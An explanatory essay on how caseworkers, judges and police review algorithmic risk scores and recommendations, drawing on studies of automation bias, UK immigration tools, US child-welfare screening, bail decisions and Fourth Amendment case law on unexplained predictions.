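The extra task made workers reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* correctly cites the experiment as evidence that people correct AI errors less often when correction takes effort, but the workers' overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the extra task and 66% without, a difference that disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect. Whether rejecting fewer figures does harm depends on which mistake is worse, accepting a wrong figure or rejecting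 a correct one, and the two are seldom equally bad in an office that decides about people's liberty or income.

Privacy International, a British campaign group, says the UK Home Office has built the same imbalance into its immigration enforcement software, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). According to PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms*, the Home Office developed IPIC from a pilot that began in 2016. The software applies "business rules", which include or exclude people's records according to set conditions, and lists recommended next steps in order of priority. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.

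Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on documents the group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. It reports that caseworkers must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with targets and a backlog will find it much easier to approve whatever the software recommends.

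The requirement to explain a rejection fits that argument well. If two caseworkers are equally unsure, the one who accepts can move straight to the next case, while the one who rejects must first write an explanation. The requirement serves a respectable purpose by recording why officials departed from the software, but acceptances leave no such record. Someone who later examines the files can learn why a caseworker spared one migrant but not why she proceeded against another, although the second decision affected the person more.

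The longer period for changing a rejection is more ambiguous, and it is hard to say how much it alone encourages a caseworker to accept. It gives managers or colleagues more time to turn a rejection into an acceptance than the reverse, which favours the software. But it could also make rejecting less frightening for a caseworker who worries about making a mistake, because she can still take it back.

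### The Home Office's answer

The Home Office had set out its position before the complaint, in a dispute over how much it had to disclose. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, summarised the department's arguments in its *Decision notice* of 11 November 2024. The Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject those they think inappropriate, and that there are no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because a member of staff still has to enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office added that IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next, not whether to grant an application or immigration bail.

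The department also said that a person reviews every IPIC recommendation "where a Home Office decision is made that would impact an irregular migrant". That is a strong assurance, but it doesn't cover how closely the person reviews the recommendation. Privacy International argues that staff who review every recommendation still have a reason to approve it. The statement about targets doesn't settle the matter either, because an office can let its staff reject as many recommendations as they like and still expect them to finish a certain number of cases a day.

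The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of the tool but did not test how caseworkers behave. It was deciding whether the department could keep parts of its manuals secret, and it ruled in the department's favour because migrants might use the details to avoid enforcement. The most useful evidence would be the share of recommendations that caseworkers reject, along with an independent check of a sample of those they accept. The decision notice and Privacy International's summary of its complaint include neither.

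The secrecy also makes it hard to know how well IPIC's recommendations are explained to caseworkers. The Home Office told the ICO that the withheld material included factors and information that caseworkers use to decide, such as barriers in a person's case, so caseworkers may see much more than the recommendation itself. Privacy International also points out that thousands of immigration records have contained wrong names, photographs or immigration statuses. If a recommendation is based on such a record, even a clear explanation won't help unless the caseworker can find out that the record is wrong.

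A second Home Office tool leaves the reviewer less to decide. Some migrants on immigration bail have to wear a GPS ankle tag, and officials review every three months whether the tag is still appropriate. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) recommends either keeping the tag or moving the person to a device that is not fixed to the body. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the reviewer can only accept or reject this recommendation, and an automatically generated "harm score" determines how long the person must stay under each form of monitoring. Officials used the tool in 1,768 reviews between May and August 2023, according to PPC Land. The Home Office's assurance about human review concerned IPIC, so it doesn't answer the criticism of the EMRT. It is also unclear whether the published descriptions of unequal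 explanations and unequal time to revise a choice apply to tools other than IPIC.

Privacy International filed a complaint about both tools with the ICO on 18 August 2025. It asked the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using them to process personal data, or at least to make them comply with data protection law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* later reported that the regulator was investigating. Privacy International's page for the documents, *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists the complaint and its annexes but no ruling.

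Other governments also rely on a human check, as the Home Office does. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world that call for such checks. He concludes that most research finds people unable to do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore make governments feel safer about flawed systems than they should. The flight simulator study supports a narrower conclusion, since people could spot the problems on their own but spotted far fewer when they had an aid to rely on. In either case, it would be sensible to adopt Green's proposal that an agency produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts a system. For IPIC, that could mean inserting some recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the caseworkers reject.

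### How much doubt does it take to reject?

A simple model shows how effort, blame and belief work together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of how any office behaves. Suppose a reviewer rejects a recommendation only if

qv > (1 − q)b + c

where q is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, v is the value she places on correcting it, b is the blame she expects if she rejects a recommendation that was right, and c is the extra work of rejecting rather than accepting. The left side is what she can expect to gain by rejecting, and the right side is what she can expect to lose. Rearranged, the condition is

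q > (b + c) / (v + b)

If v and b are both 10 and rejecting takes no extra work, she rejects when q is above 10/20, or 0.5, so she chooses whichever answer she thinks is more likely. If the office requires a written explanation for each rejection, and she weighs that effort at 4, the threshold rises to 14/20, or 0.7. She will then accept even recommendations that she thinks have a 50% to 70% chance of being wrong.

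Blame can also raise the threshold, even without extra paperwork. If b is 30 instead of 10 and c is 0, she needs a q of 0.75. Caring more about the person affected lowers the threshold. With v at 30, b at 10 and c still at 4 for the written explanation, it falls to 0.35. An office can also lower it by requiring equally long explanations for acceptances, which brings c back to 0 while keeping the record.

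Without an explanation, the reviewer can't tell a weak recommendation from a strong one, so she has to assign every recommendation the same probability q of being wrong, based on what she thinks of the system in general. Suppose she knows that 20 out of 100 recommendations are wrong. She then sets q at 0.2 for each one and accepts all 100, including the 20 errors.

Suppose instead that the screen shows the grounds, and that 25 of the recommendations rest on an old address. Of these, 15 are wrong, so q is 0.6. If rejecting takes no extra work, she rejects all 25, which stops 15 of the 20 errors but also blocks 10 correct recommendations. If the paperwork for each rejection adds a burden of 4, a q of 0.6 is too low to justify rejecting them. She then accepts all 100 as before, even though the explanation gave her useful information.

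She could check the 25 addresses first. A check that settles the matter removes the risk of blame, but it takes work too. With q at 0.2, the expected benefit of checking a recommendation is 0.2 × 10 = 2 if rejecting takes no extra work, and 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2 if she has to write an explanation afterwards. If the work of checking amounts to 1.5 on the same scale, it is worthwhile only in the first case. The extra work of rejecting can therefore discourage her from looking for errors at all. Missing reasons add to the problem, because each check takes longer when she doesn't know where to look.

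The model applies to a reviewer who has already stopped to ask whether the recommendation might be wrong, so it does not explain everything that happened in the flight simulator. A student who had looked at the gauge knew that the recommendation was wrong, so q was 1, and pressing the right button took no more effort than pressing the wrong one. Students who followed the aid had either not looked at the gauge or not taken in what they saw.

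It also does not predict that she will always defer. In the example with 575 flags, q is 0.86, and a reviewer who knew this would reject every flag even with the written explanation, including the 80 that are correct. If she mistook the system's 80% catch rate for its precision, she would put q at 0.2 and accept every flag, including the 495 that are wrong. Without reasons for individual cases, she decides every case on the list by her opinion of the system as a whole. In some offices that researchers have studied, reviewers have such a low opinion of the score that they disregard it.

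## When do reviewers act on some scores and ignore others?

Most reviewers follow some scores and ignore others. One way they choose is selective adherence, which means trusting a score only when it fits what they already believe.

In the extreme case, selective adherence doesn't change any decisions. A reviewer who has already decided to investigate a man will do so whatever his score is, and will mention the score only if it is high. An auditor who then reads the file sees a high score recorded in support of the decision, and can't tell that the reviewer would have made the same decision without it.

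A score can change the outcome if the reviewer is unsure and prejudice affects how much she believes the score. Suppose she has slight doubts about two claimants, a citizen and a foreigner, who have the same high score. If she finds the score convincing only in the foreigner's case, she will investigate only him, whereas without the score she might have investigated neither.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

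Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, two scholars of public administration, looked for this pattern in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants had to judge teachers, given a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. If people are especially prone to defer to machines, participants should have followed the prediction more often when they thought it came from an algorithm.

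They did not do so in the first experiment (605 participants) or the second (904 participants). The second experiment also varied the ethnic background of the teacher who received a poor predicted rating. Participants were more inclined to follow a poor rating when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the rating came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

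The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again showed no extra deference to the algorithm, but this time the teacher's ethnic background made no clear difference either. The researchers ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, though civil servants may also take more care than other people to look fair in a survey. The earlier result may also have been due to chance. A small sample is an unlikely explanation, since this experiment was the largest of the three.

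These experiments conflict less with the flight simulator study than they seem to. Skitka's group compared people with and without an automated aid, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a machine's advice with the same advice from a person. People may defer too much to advice from either source.

*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They were also more likely to trust and follow recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Officers who trust their own judgment may therefore reject a faulty recommendation, but a fair system will do little to correct officers who are prejudiced.

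Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied race directly in a 2019 experiment with 554 online workers, who estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if a judge released them. Even when they saw a risk score, the workers predicted less accurately than the score alone. Seeing the score led them to rate black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky.

In a later experiment with 2,140 people, Green and Chen found that seeing a score also made participants react more strongly to increases in risk when deciding whom to detain. This widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. The gap can widen even if people treat equal risks equally, because giving risk more weight disadvantages whichever group has higher risk estimates on average. None of the participants were judges, and their answers did not determine whether any defendant was jailed.

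### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers see what trained staff do with wrong scores in real cases. In August 2016, Allegheny County's child welfare hotline began showing its call workers a score from 1 to 20 for most reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The score estimated the risk that the authorities would later place the child outside the home or that someone would report the child again. The call worker decided whether the county should investigate.

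For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, which made some displayed scores too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

Once the workers had the tool's scores, they sent more of the high-risk reports for investigation and fewer of the others. The overall share they sent was about 45% both before and after August 2016, probably because the agency investigated as many reports as its resources allowed.

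They also seemed to notice when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The visits to the families supported these choices. Of the investigated families whose scores were too low, social workers accepted more than half for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

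The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. If the score for risk of placement outside the home was 18 or more, the screen labelled an investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the report. Staff were more likely to drop reports labelled by mistake (43%, against 34% of all reports with the label), but they still investigated more than half of them. At lower displayed scores, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones.

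De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to the other information they had. The workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family in the county's records, where the entries that the software had read as zero were still correct. They had also done the job before the tool existed, and new staff who have always had a score might do worse.

The corrected scores are an imperfect measure. Some differed from the displayed scores because the facts on record, such as who was suspected of harming the child, had changed since the call, though the researchers think this mattered less than the zeros. A bigger gap in the evidence is that social workers made no such visits after reports the hotline had dropped, so we can't tell from the visits how many of those children needed help.

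### What caseworkers said about the scores

Records like Allegheny's show when workers departed from a score, but not why. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) came closer to explaining why by analysing verbatim transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided whether to investigate 207 reports of possible maltreatment. The county had just introduced a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from 460 items about past contact with child welfare and public benefits. The county randomly assigned teams to work with or without the score.

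A team with access to the score read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view before opening the score. If the score matched the team's view, the caseworkers said so and went on to the next report. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that matched the team's assessment.

Scores in the middle of the range got little attention. One caseworker said of a 12: "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." The screen showed how often children with each score later went into care outside the home. The chance was below 5% for scores under 9 and reached 35% for a score of 20. A team could have used these percentages to set a threshold for investigating, but the caseworkers discussed only the scores.

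Ignoring a middling score may be sensible if it barely changes the odds. The teams' response to surprisingly high or low scores is harder to defend. They usually looked for something wrong with the score instead of reconsidering. They said it gave too much weight to a family's past or to alcohol, or missed what was going on at home. One team dropped a report with a score of 19 because the recorded problems were old and the county had already investigated them.

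Some of these objections were sound. The model did not use the new report, so a fresh injury could not raise the score. Others were guesses, and at least one was wrong. Caseworkers assumed that the model used parents' criminal records, but it did not. The screen did not list the items behind a score, so a team that blamed a high score on alcohol could not check whether that was right. An unexplained score is easy to dismiss because almost any explanation of the disagreement will sound plausible.

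The researchers found only two reports on which a score changed the team's decision. The caseworkers had planned to drop both reports, but decided to pursue the concerns after seeing scores of 16 and 20. In one other discussion, they worried that a report's score might lead a supervisor to reverse their decision to drop it.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical association between the scores and the decisions. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the sample was small. By a rough calculation from their published estimate, the odds of an investigation could still be almost 80% higher for a score ten points higher. The caseworkers were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them.

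Scores had more effect in a larger trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Supervisors who could see a score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. In the wider trial in Douglas County, caseworkers with access to the score were also slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. High scores seem to influence reviewers more than low or medium ones do.

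### Judges and risk scores

Many American states give bail judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence before trial, and some also recommend a decision. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright isolated the effect of the recommendation with a natural experiment in which judges received one in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even when the predicted risk was the same.

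Albright suggests that recommendations reduce a judge's liability for mistakes. If so, this is another case of people deferring because they fear blame, though here it made judges more lenient rather than harsher. The evidence is indirect, because Albright infers the motive from the judges' decisions.

Elections can also change how judges use a score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Shortly afterwards they returned to their usual practice, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed. A defendant's chance of release therefore depended partly on the date, and a judge who detained him could still cite the recommendation.

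Sentencing judges consider more than future risk. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, where judges receive risk scores for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies. The judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whose age raised their scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Someone who judged these decisions only by reoffending would count the leniency as an error, although the judges may have had a good legal reason for it.

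### How to tell judgment from arbitrary choice

An obvious test is to compare people with the same score whom the reviewer pursued with those she spared. If she knows something useful that the score leaves out, the people she spared should turn out to be less of a risk. If both groups turn out to be equally risky, her choices among them were no better than chance.

A benefits office could run a version of this test on the 575 flags from the earlier example, of which 80 are correct. If a reviewer picked 100 flags at random, about 14 would be correct, and anything from 8 to 20 could easily be luck. A reviewer who finds 30 is clearly doing better than chance. But to learn that random picking would find about 14, the office would first have to fully check a random sample of flags, including some that its reviewers would drop.

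Courts can't easily do the same, because when a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether that person would have missed a court date, which is what the judge was trying to predict. Suppose we compare a judge who releases 800 of 1,000 defendants with a system that recommends releasing the 800 with the lowest scores.

| Judge's decision | System's recommendation | Defendants | Missed court or arrested again |
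|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 700 | 100 |
| Release | Detain | 100 | 36 |
| Detain | Release | 100 | Unknown |
| Detain | Detain | 100 | Unknown |

Of the 800 people the judge released, 136 (17%) got into trouble. The rate was 36% among the 100 she released against the system's advice and 14% among the 700 whom the system would also have released. Some difference was to be expected, because the system had already rated those 100 people as riskier. She should be judged on whether they did worse than the 100 people she detained in their place would have done if released.

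Nobody knows how those 100 would have behaved. If none of them had got into trouble, following the system would have produced 100 cases of misconduct among 800 releases, or 12.5%. If all of them had, the figure would be 25%. The judge's rate was 17%, so she did better than the system only if more than 36 of those 100 detainees would have got into trouble.

The comparison has to hold the number of releases constant. A judge who released only 500 people would probably see less misconduct than the system, even if she predicted no better, because she took fewer risks. If the numbers are equal, any difference in misconduct comes from whom she chose to release.

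*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the missing outcomes by comparing judges. Suppose a second judge gets a similar mix of defendants by chance and releases nearly everyone with a low score. If 120 of her 800 low scorers commit misconduct, then about 20 of the 100 people whom the first judge detained would have done so if released. The first judge's overrides therefore made things worse, because they prevented about 20 cases of misconduct but allowed 36.

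Few judges release everyone below a given score, so Angelova and colleagues had to extrapolate. For people below that score, they looked at how misconduct varied with the share a judge released, then extended the pattern to a judge who would release them all. They applied this method to 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region. The court assigned judges by shift, so defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge almost at random.

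These judges knew more about the score than the Dutch benefits staff did. The report on each defendant listed the factors the system had used, and the judges had been trained in how the scoring worked. They still often disagreed with it. 54% of the defendants the system recommended detaining went free, and 12% of those it recommended releasing stayed in jail, some because they did not pay the bail the judge had set.

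On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the scores at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the system, and nearly 70% could have achieved less misconduct by flipping a coin. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the system, so a ban on overrides would have lost some useful judgment.

Good and bad judges overrode the system about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an auditor who only counted overrides would have missed the difference between them. The better judges seem to have made good use of facts that the system ignored. The others gave too much weight to details such as an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of risk. These weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for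 serious violence while on release.

In a survey, the less accurate judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting bail, while the more accurate judges said they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford to pay. These answers are consistent with the court data, though judges' accounts of their own reasons are weaker evidence than their decisions.

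The results depend on the extrapolation and on the assumption that judges aimed only to prevent misconduct. That assumption is more reasonable here than in sentencing, because the law required these judges to consider nothing else. The findings also held up under other definitions of misconduct and when racial groups were analyzed separately. Without the chance assignment of judges, the best and worst assumptions about the detained defendants would have put the share of judges who did worse than the system anywhere from 0% to 98%.

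Even this method could not reliably identify the good judges, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. A court could use it to show that its judges' overrides do harm on average, but not to tell a particular defendant whether the judge who overrode the system in his case was one of the good 10%.

### Why the studies disagree

The hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected some of their system's errors, while most of the bail judges made their system's results worse. This may be partly because their tasks differed. A worker who knows a family's history can notice that a score is oddly low. The judges had to predict behaviour that nobody can foresee with much confidence, and do it better than a system that was working normally. They also usually decided from the written report before the hearing, and hearings rarely lasted five minutes.

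Allegheny's workers also followed the score more than the teams in Douglas County did. They could see it when they decided, and they needed approval to reject the highest scores. In Douglas County, the caseworkers shared their opinions with each other before they saw the score, so changing their minds meant backing down in front of colleagues. Showing the score late protects a team's independent view, but it may also make the team less willing to take the score into account.

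The findings on race are the hardest to reconcile. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise an earlier working paper in which Albright found that the racial gap in detention grew after Kentucky judges began using risk scores in bail decisions. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the system more closely, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from its lenient advice. Stevenson and Doleac also found signs that racial disparities grew in the Virginia courts that relied most on scores.

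The child welfare studies look more reassuring. In Allegheny County, investigations of the highest-risk reports rose for both black and white children, slightly more for white children. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in Northampton County. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties in eight states and found that risk tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1%. The reductions were concentrated among children at fairly low risk and among black and Hispanic children.

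These results can all be true. Part of the Kentucky gap came from differences between counties, which a study of a single county can't detect. An unchanged average can also hide individual reviewers who use scores unfairly, if others lean the opposite way. The direction of the advice matters too. If reviewers more readily believe favorable scores about white people, a system that mostly recommends leniency will help white people most, while one that mostly warns of danger could lead reviewers to intervene less often with white people than with others who have the same score.

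## Can American police stop or search someone on a score they cannot explain?

Unlike a benefits reviewer, who can usually open a file without justifying the choice, an American police officer needs a reason to stop someone in the street or search their home. A judge may later decide whether that reason was good enough. The Supreme Court has not ruled on an officer whose only reason was a score. Its decisions on drug dogs and anonymous tips, and lower courts' decisions on gunshot detectors, suggest that an unexplained score would probably not be enough by itself but could help to justify a stop alongside other facts.

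### Reasonable suspicion and probable cause

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and seizures and allows judges to issue warrants only on "probable cause". Until 1968, police generally needed probable cause to seize anyone. The Supreme Court relaxed that rule in *Terry v. Ohio*. A Cleveland detective had watched two men repeatedly walk past a shop window, peer in and confer. He suspected a robbery, stopped them and a third man, patted down their clothes and found guns on two of the three. The Court held that an officer may briefly stop someone if he can point to "specific and articulable facts" which, together with rational inferences from them, justify the intrusion. He may also pat the person down if he reasonably believes that the person is armed. Courts now call the standard for the stop *reasonable suspicion*, and a hunch does not meet it.

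*Probable cause* is the higher standard, which police need for an arrest or a search of a home. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Court described it as a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime, judged from all the circumstances. The Court has declined to express either standard as a percentage.

Officers usually have to defend their reasons only afterward. If a search turns up a gun and prosecutors bring charges, the defendant can argue that the search was unlawful and ask the judge to exclude the gun. If police find nothing and release the person, he or she would have to sue to challenge the search in court, which few people do. Judges therefore mostly review searches that found something.

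### The Contraband Detector

In *Plausible Cause*, the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez (2017) considers how these standards would apply to an imaginary tool called the Contraband Detector, which uses more than 100 kinds of data to predict which homes contain illegal weapons. The first version was right 30% of the time, but the tool has since improved to about 80%, and data scientists have audited it. It displays an address, such as "285 Court St., Apt. 2L", but gives no reason. Brennan-Marquez asks whether a judge should sign a warrant to search that apartment when the only fact the police can offer is the tool's record.

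The 80% in this example is the tool's precision, compared with 14% for the system with 575 flags. If probable cause is just a matter of probability, it is hard to see why the judge should refuse the warrant, or why a judge is needed at all, since a machine could issue a warrant each time the tool flagged an address.

Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse, because an inference of wrongdoing must be *plausible*. This means that wrongdoing would explain the facts police have observed, and would do so better than an innocent account. The officers must be able to give that explanation, and the judge must be able to question it. Brennan-Marquez largely leaves open whether the inference must also reach some numerical probability, which measures how often inferences like it turn out to be true.

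He illustrates the difference with a lanky 18-year-old who has heart palpitations and reads about Marfan's syndrome, a rare tissue disorder. The boy's suspicion that he has it is improbable, but it is plausible because the disorder would explain both his palpitations and his build, so he has good grounds to call a doctor. The Detector's suspicion about apartment 2L is probable, but it is not plausible because nobody can say what about the apartment points to a weapon.

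A reason can also include too few facts to justify a search. Suppose that 80% of homes using ten times the average amount of electricity are being used to make drugs. An officer can easily explain the connection, but the occupant might be a keen cook or run a computer server at home, and the officer cannot tell from the electricity bill which explanation is right. Brennan-Marquez therefore argues that the facts behind an inference must be known, traceable and detailed enough for someone to compare different explanations. One or two indicators printed next to a score would often fail this test.

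Brennan-Marquez argues that the Supreme Court has long reasoned this way. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern where they suspected the bartender of selling heroin. They also searched the customers and found heroin on one man. The Court ruled against the search because the officers knew nothing about him except that he was there. Brennan-Marquez doubts that the result would have changed if a study had shown that 51% of the tavern's afternoon customers were involved with drugs, though this is a guess because nobody offered the Court such a study.

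In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), by contrast, the Supreme Court upheld the stop. Federal agents had stopped an airline passenger who spent more than 20 hours flying from Honolulu to Miami and back for a stay of about 48 hours. He had paid $2,100 for his tickets in $20 bills, checked no luggage, looked nervous and seemed to be using a false name. Each fact had a possible innocent explanation, but drug smuggling explained them all. When a justice asked at the hearing about someone who made the same trip on Super Bowl weekend, the government's lawyer agreed that the game would have been an obvious innocent explanation.

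Brennan-Marquez argues that courts should insist on explanations even if a machine makes fewer mistakes without them, mainly because judges have to protect other values besides accuracy. If the Detector relied on people's religion or political associations, a judge would want to know, no matter how well these predicted crime. He also thinks people whose conduct looks lawful should get the benefit of the best innocent explanation, an idea he connects with the rule against vague laws. And officers who know they will have to explain themselves may behave better from the start.

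The point about religion is weaker than it seems, because an auditor could test whether religion affects the tool's scores without anyone having to explain the score for a particular address. But the audit would have to happen before the judge saw the warrant application, and the judge would have to trust the auditor.

### Can the score count for something?

Michael Rich's *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016) examines programs that pick out individuals as likely criminals. Such a program not only supplies facts but also draws inferences from them, which until now only people have done. Brennan-Marquez reports Rich's objection that a program cannot consider all the circumstances because its training limits what it can take into account, while a person can always, at least potentially, add a new fact. For example, if the officers had just watched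 the tenant of apartment 2L move out, they would have information that the Detector lacked.

Rich also argues that a group's average likelihood of guilt cannot justify searching each person in it. Suppose police search ten people, five of whom are almost certainly criminals and five almost certainly not. The average might amount to probable cause, but the police have no grounds to search the five who are almost certainly innocent.

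The Detector could have a similar hidden problem. Suppose that 70 of every 100 addresses rest on recent data and 68 of those are correct, while the other 30 rest on records about former tenants and only 12 of those are correct. The tool is right 80% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time for people in the second group. An officer who sees only an address can't tell which group it belongs to. The auditors should have measured the two groups separately, but they would first have had to suspect that the groups differed.

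Still, Rich would let courts consider the output together with everything else the police know. Brennan-Marquez agrees that a prediction can be one fact among several, but only if people can understand it, so he would exclude a tool like the Detector altogether. In *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion*, Andrew Ferguson (2012) pointed out that courts already weigh probabilities when they rely on informants' tips or "high crime areas". He expected them to treat a computer's prediction as a "plus factor" (quoted in Arcila's 2014 reply).

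*Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (Emily Berman, 2020) argues that a prediction must be accurate to justify a search, but that no level of accuracy is enough, because the requirement of individualised suspicion also protects dignity, autonomy and fair procedure. In Berman's example, an officer stops a car for rolling through a stoplight, and the officer's computer predicts, with 80% accuracy, that the car is probably carrying drugs. On her view, even a higher hit rate would not justify searching someone only because he resembles other people who broke the law.

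Berman admits that individualised evidence has proven very hard to define. Suppose a reliable study finds drugs in 60% of the dormitory rooms at one college. The finding is specific to that college but does not distinguish one room from another. Courts would reject it as grounds for searching a particular room, but they have never clearly explained where the line between general and individualised evidence falls.

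### The case for measured hit rates

Some scholars think no line separates statistical evidence from other evidence, because all evidence is statistical. An officer who says that the driver of a weaving car seemed drunk is relying on a generalisation about why cars weave. According to Brennan-Marquez, Jane Bambauer accepts that some generalisations are more specific than others but sees only a difference of degree between general and particular evidence. If she is right, an officer's account is also a prediction, usually with an error rate that nobody has measured.

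Bambauer would judge an investigative method by how often it finds wrongdoing, its "hit rate", and by how many innocent people it affects, its "hassle rate". Suppose 98,000 homes in a city contain no illegal weapon. If police search 1,000 homes picked by the Detector, they find 800 weapons and wrongly search 200 homes, about one innocent home in 490. Officers who use their own judgment and are right 20% of the time have to search 4,000 homes to find as many weapons, and they wrongly search 3,200, about one innocent home in 31. In this invented example, someone who cares about privacy might prefer the machine.

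Max Minzner wants judges to consider success rates when deciding whether police had probable cause. Erica Goldberg would express the standard in numbers, at least where suspicion comes from a machine or tool. Ric Simmons would use big data to determine both probable cause and reasonable suspicion. Berman disagrees with them but accepts that much of this work comes from a valid concern about bias. The present standards are so vague that they leave officers and judges a lot of discretion, which a number would reduce.

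These scholars have plenty of court decisions to criticize. Lindsey Barrett's *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms* cites a federal judge who found that courts near the Mexican border had accepted both a "suspiciously dirty" car and a "suspiciously squeaky-clean" one as grounds for a stop. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car carrying three men and arrested all three. One of them, Pringle, argued that there was only a one-in-three chance the drugs were his. The Supreme Court replied that an officer could reasonably infer that all three were in business together. The inference is plausible, but the Court had no figures on how often it is correct.

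Real officers can also do much worse than the 20% in the example. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal court found that only 6% of police stops had led to an arrest, although the law had for 45 years required officers to justify stops with specific facts.

Brennan-Marquez accepts that all evidence may be statistical at some level. He replies that a suspicion is still particular if the pieces of evidence fit together into an explanation. This preserves the distinction between particular and purely statistical suspicion, but it doesn't help much if officers' explanations are usually wrong.

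One problem with a numerical standard is that somebody must choose the number. Courts treat reasonable suspicion as well below 50%. If 14% of a tool's flags were correct, that would be more than double the share of New York's stops that led to arrests, and a court that looked only at probability might accept it. Police could then lawfully stop six innocent people for every guilty one, on grounds nobody could explain to them. It is also unclear who would keep measuring the tool's accuracy after the first audit. The Detector once had a hit rate of 30%, and it could fall back if people's habits changed.

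### Drug dogs

The Supreme Court has said that a drug-sniffing dog's alert can justify a search, even though the dog cannot give reasons. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a dog named Aldo alerted at the door handle of a truck. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo had been trained to detect. Florida's highest court had required the state to produce the dog's full records, including how often he had been wrong on patrol. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a judge should consider whether all the facts would make a sensible person expect to find evidence, rather than apply a fixed checklist. If a dog has done well in proper tests, a court may presume that its alert justifies a search, but the defendant can dispute this.

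This ruling is the best precedent for a police force that wants to rely on the Detector, because the Court accepted a dog's alert that nobody could explain based on the dog's performance in tests. But it should also trouble those who favour measured hit rates. Suppose a dog has the same error rates as the system with 575 flags, and one car in 100 carries drugs. The dog could pass its tests easily, but only 14% of its alerts on the road would be correct. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a search even though police had found drugs after only about 60% of the dog's alerts.

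Brennan-Marquez distinguishes drug-sniffing dogs from the Detector by what the officer knows. An officer knows that a dog responds to the smell of drugs and can see the conditions in which it is working, but he has nothing similar to check when the Detector gives him an address. Lower courts have sometimes refused to rely on a dog's alert because of those conditions or doubts about what the dog smelled. One judge discounted an alert by a dog with good credentials because it was working in sweltering heat. In another case, an appeals court wanted a trial to settle whether a dog had smelled drugs on some cash or only the cash itself.

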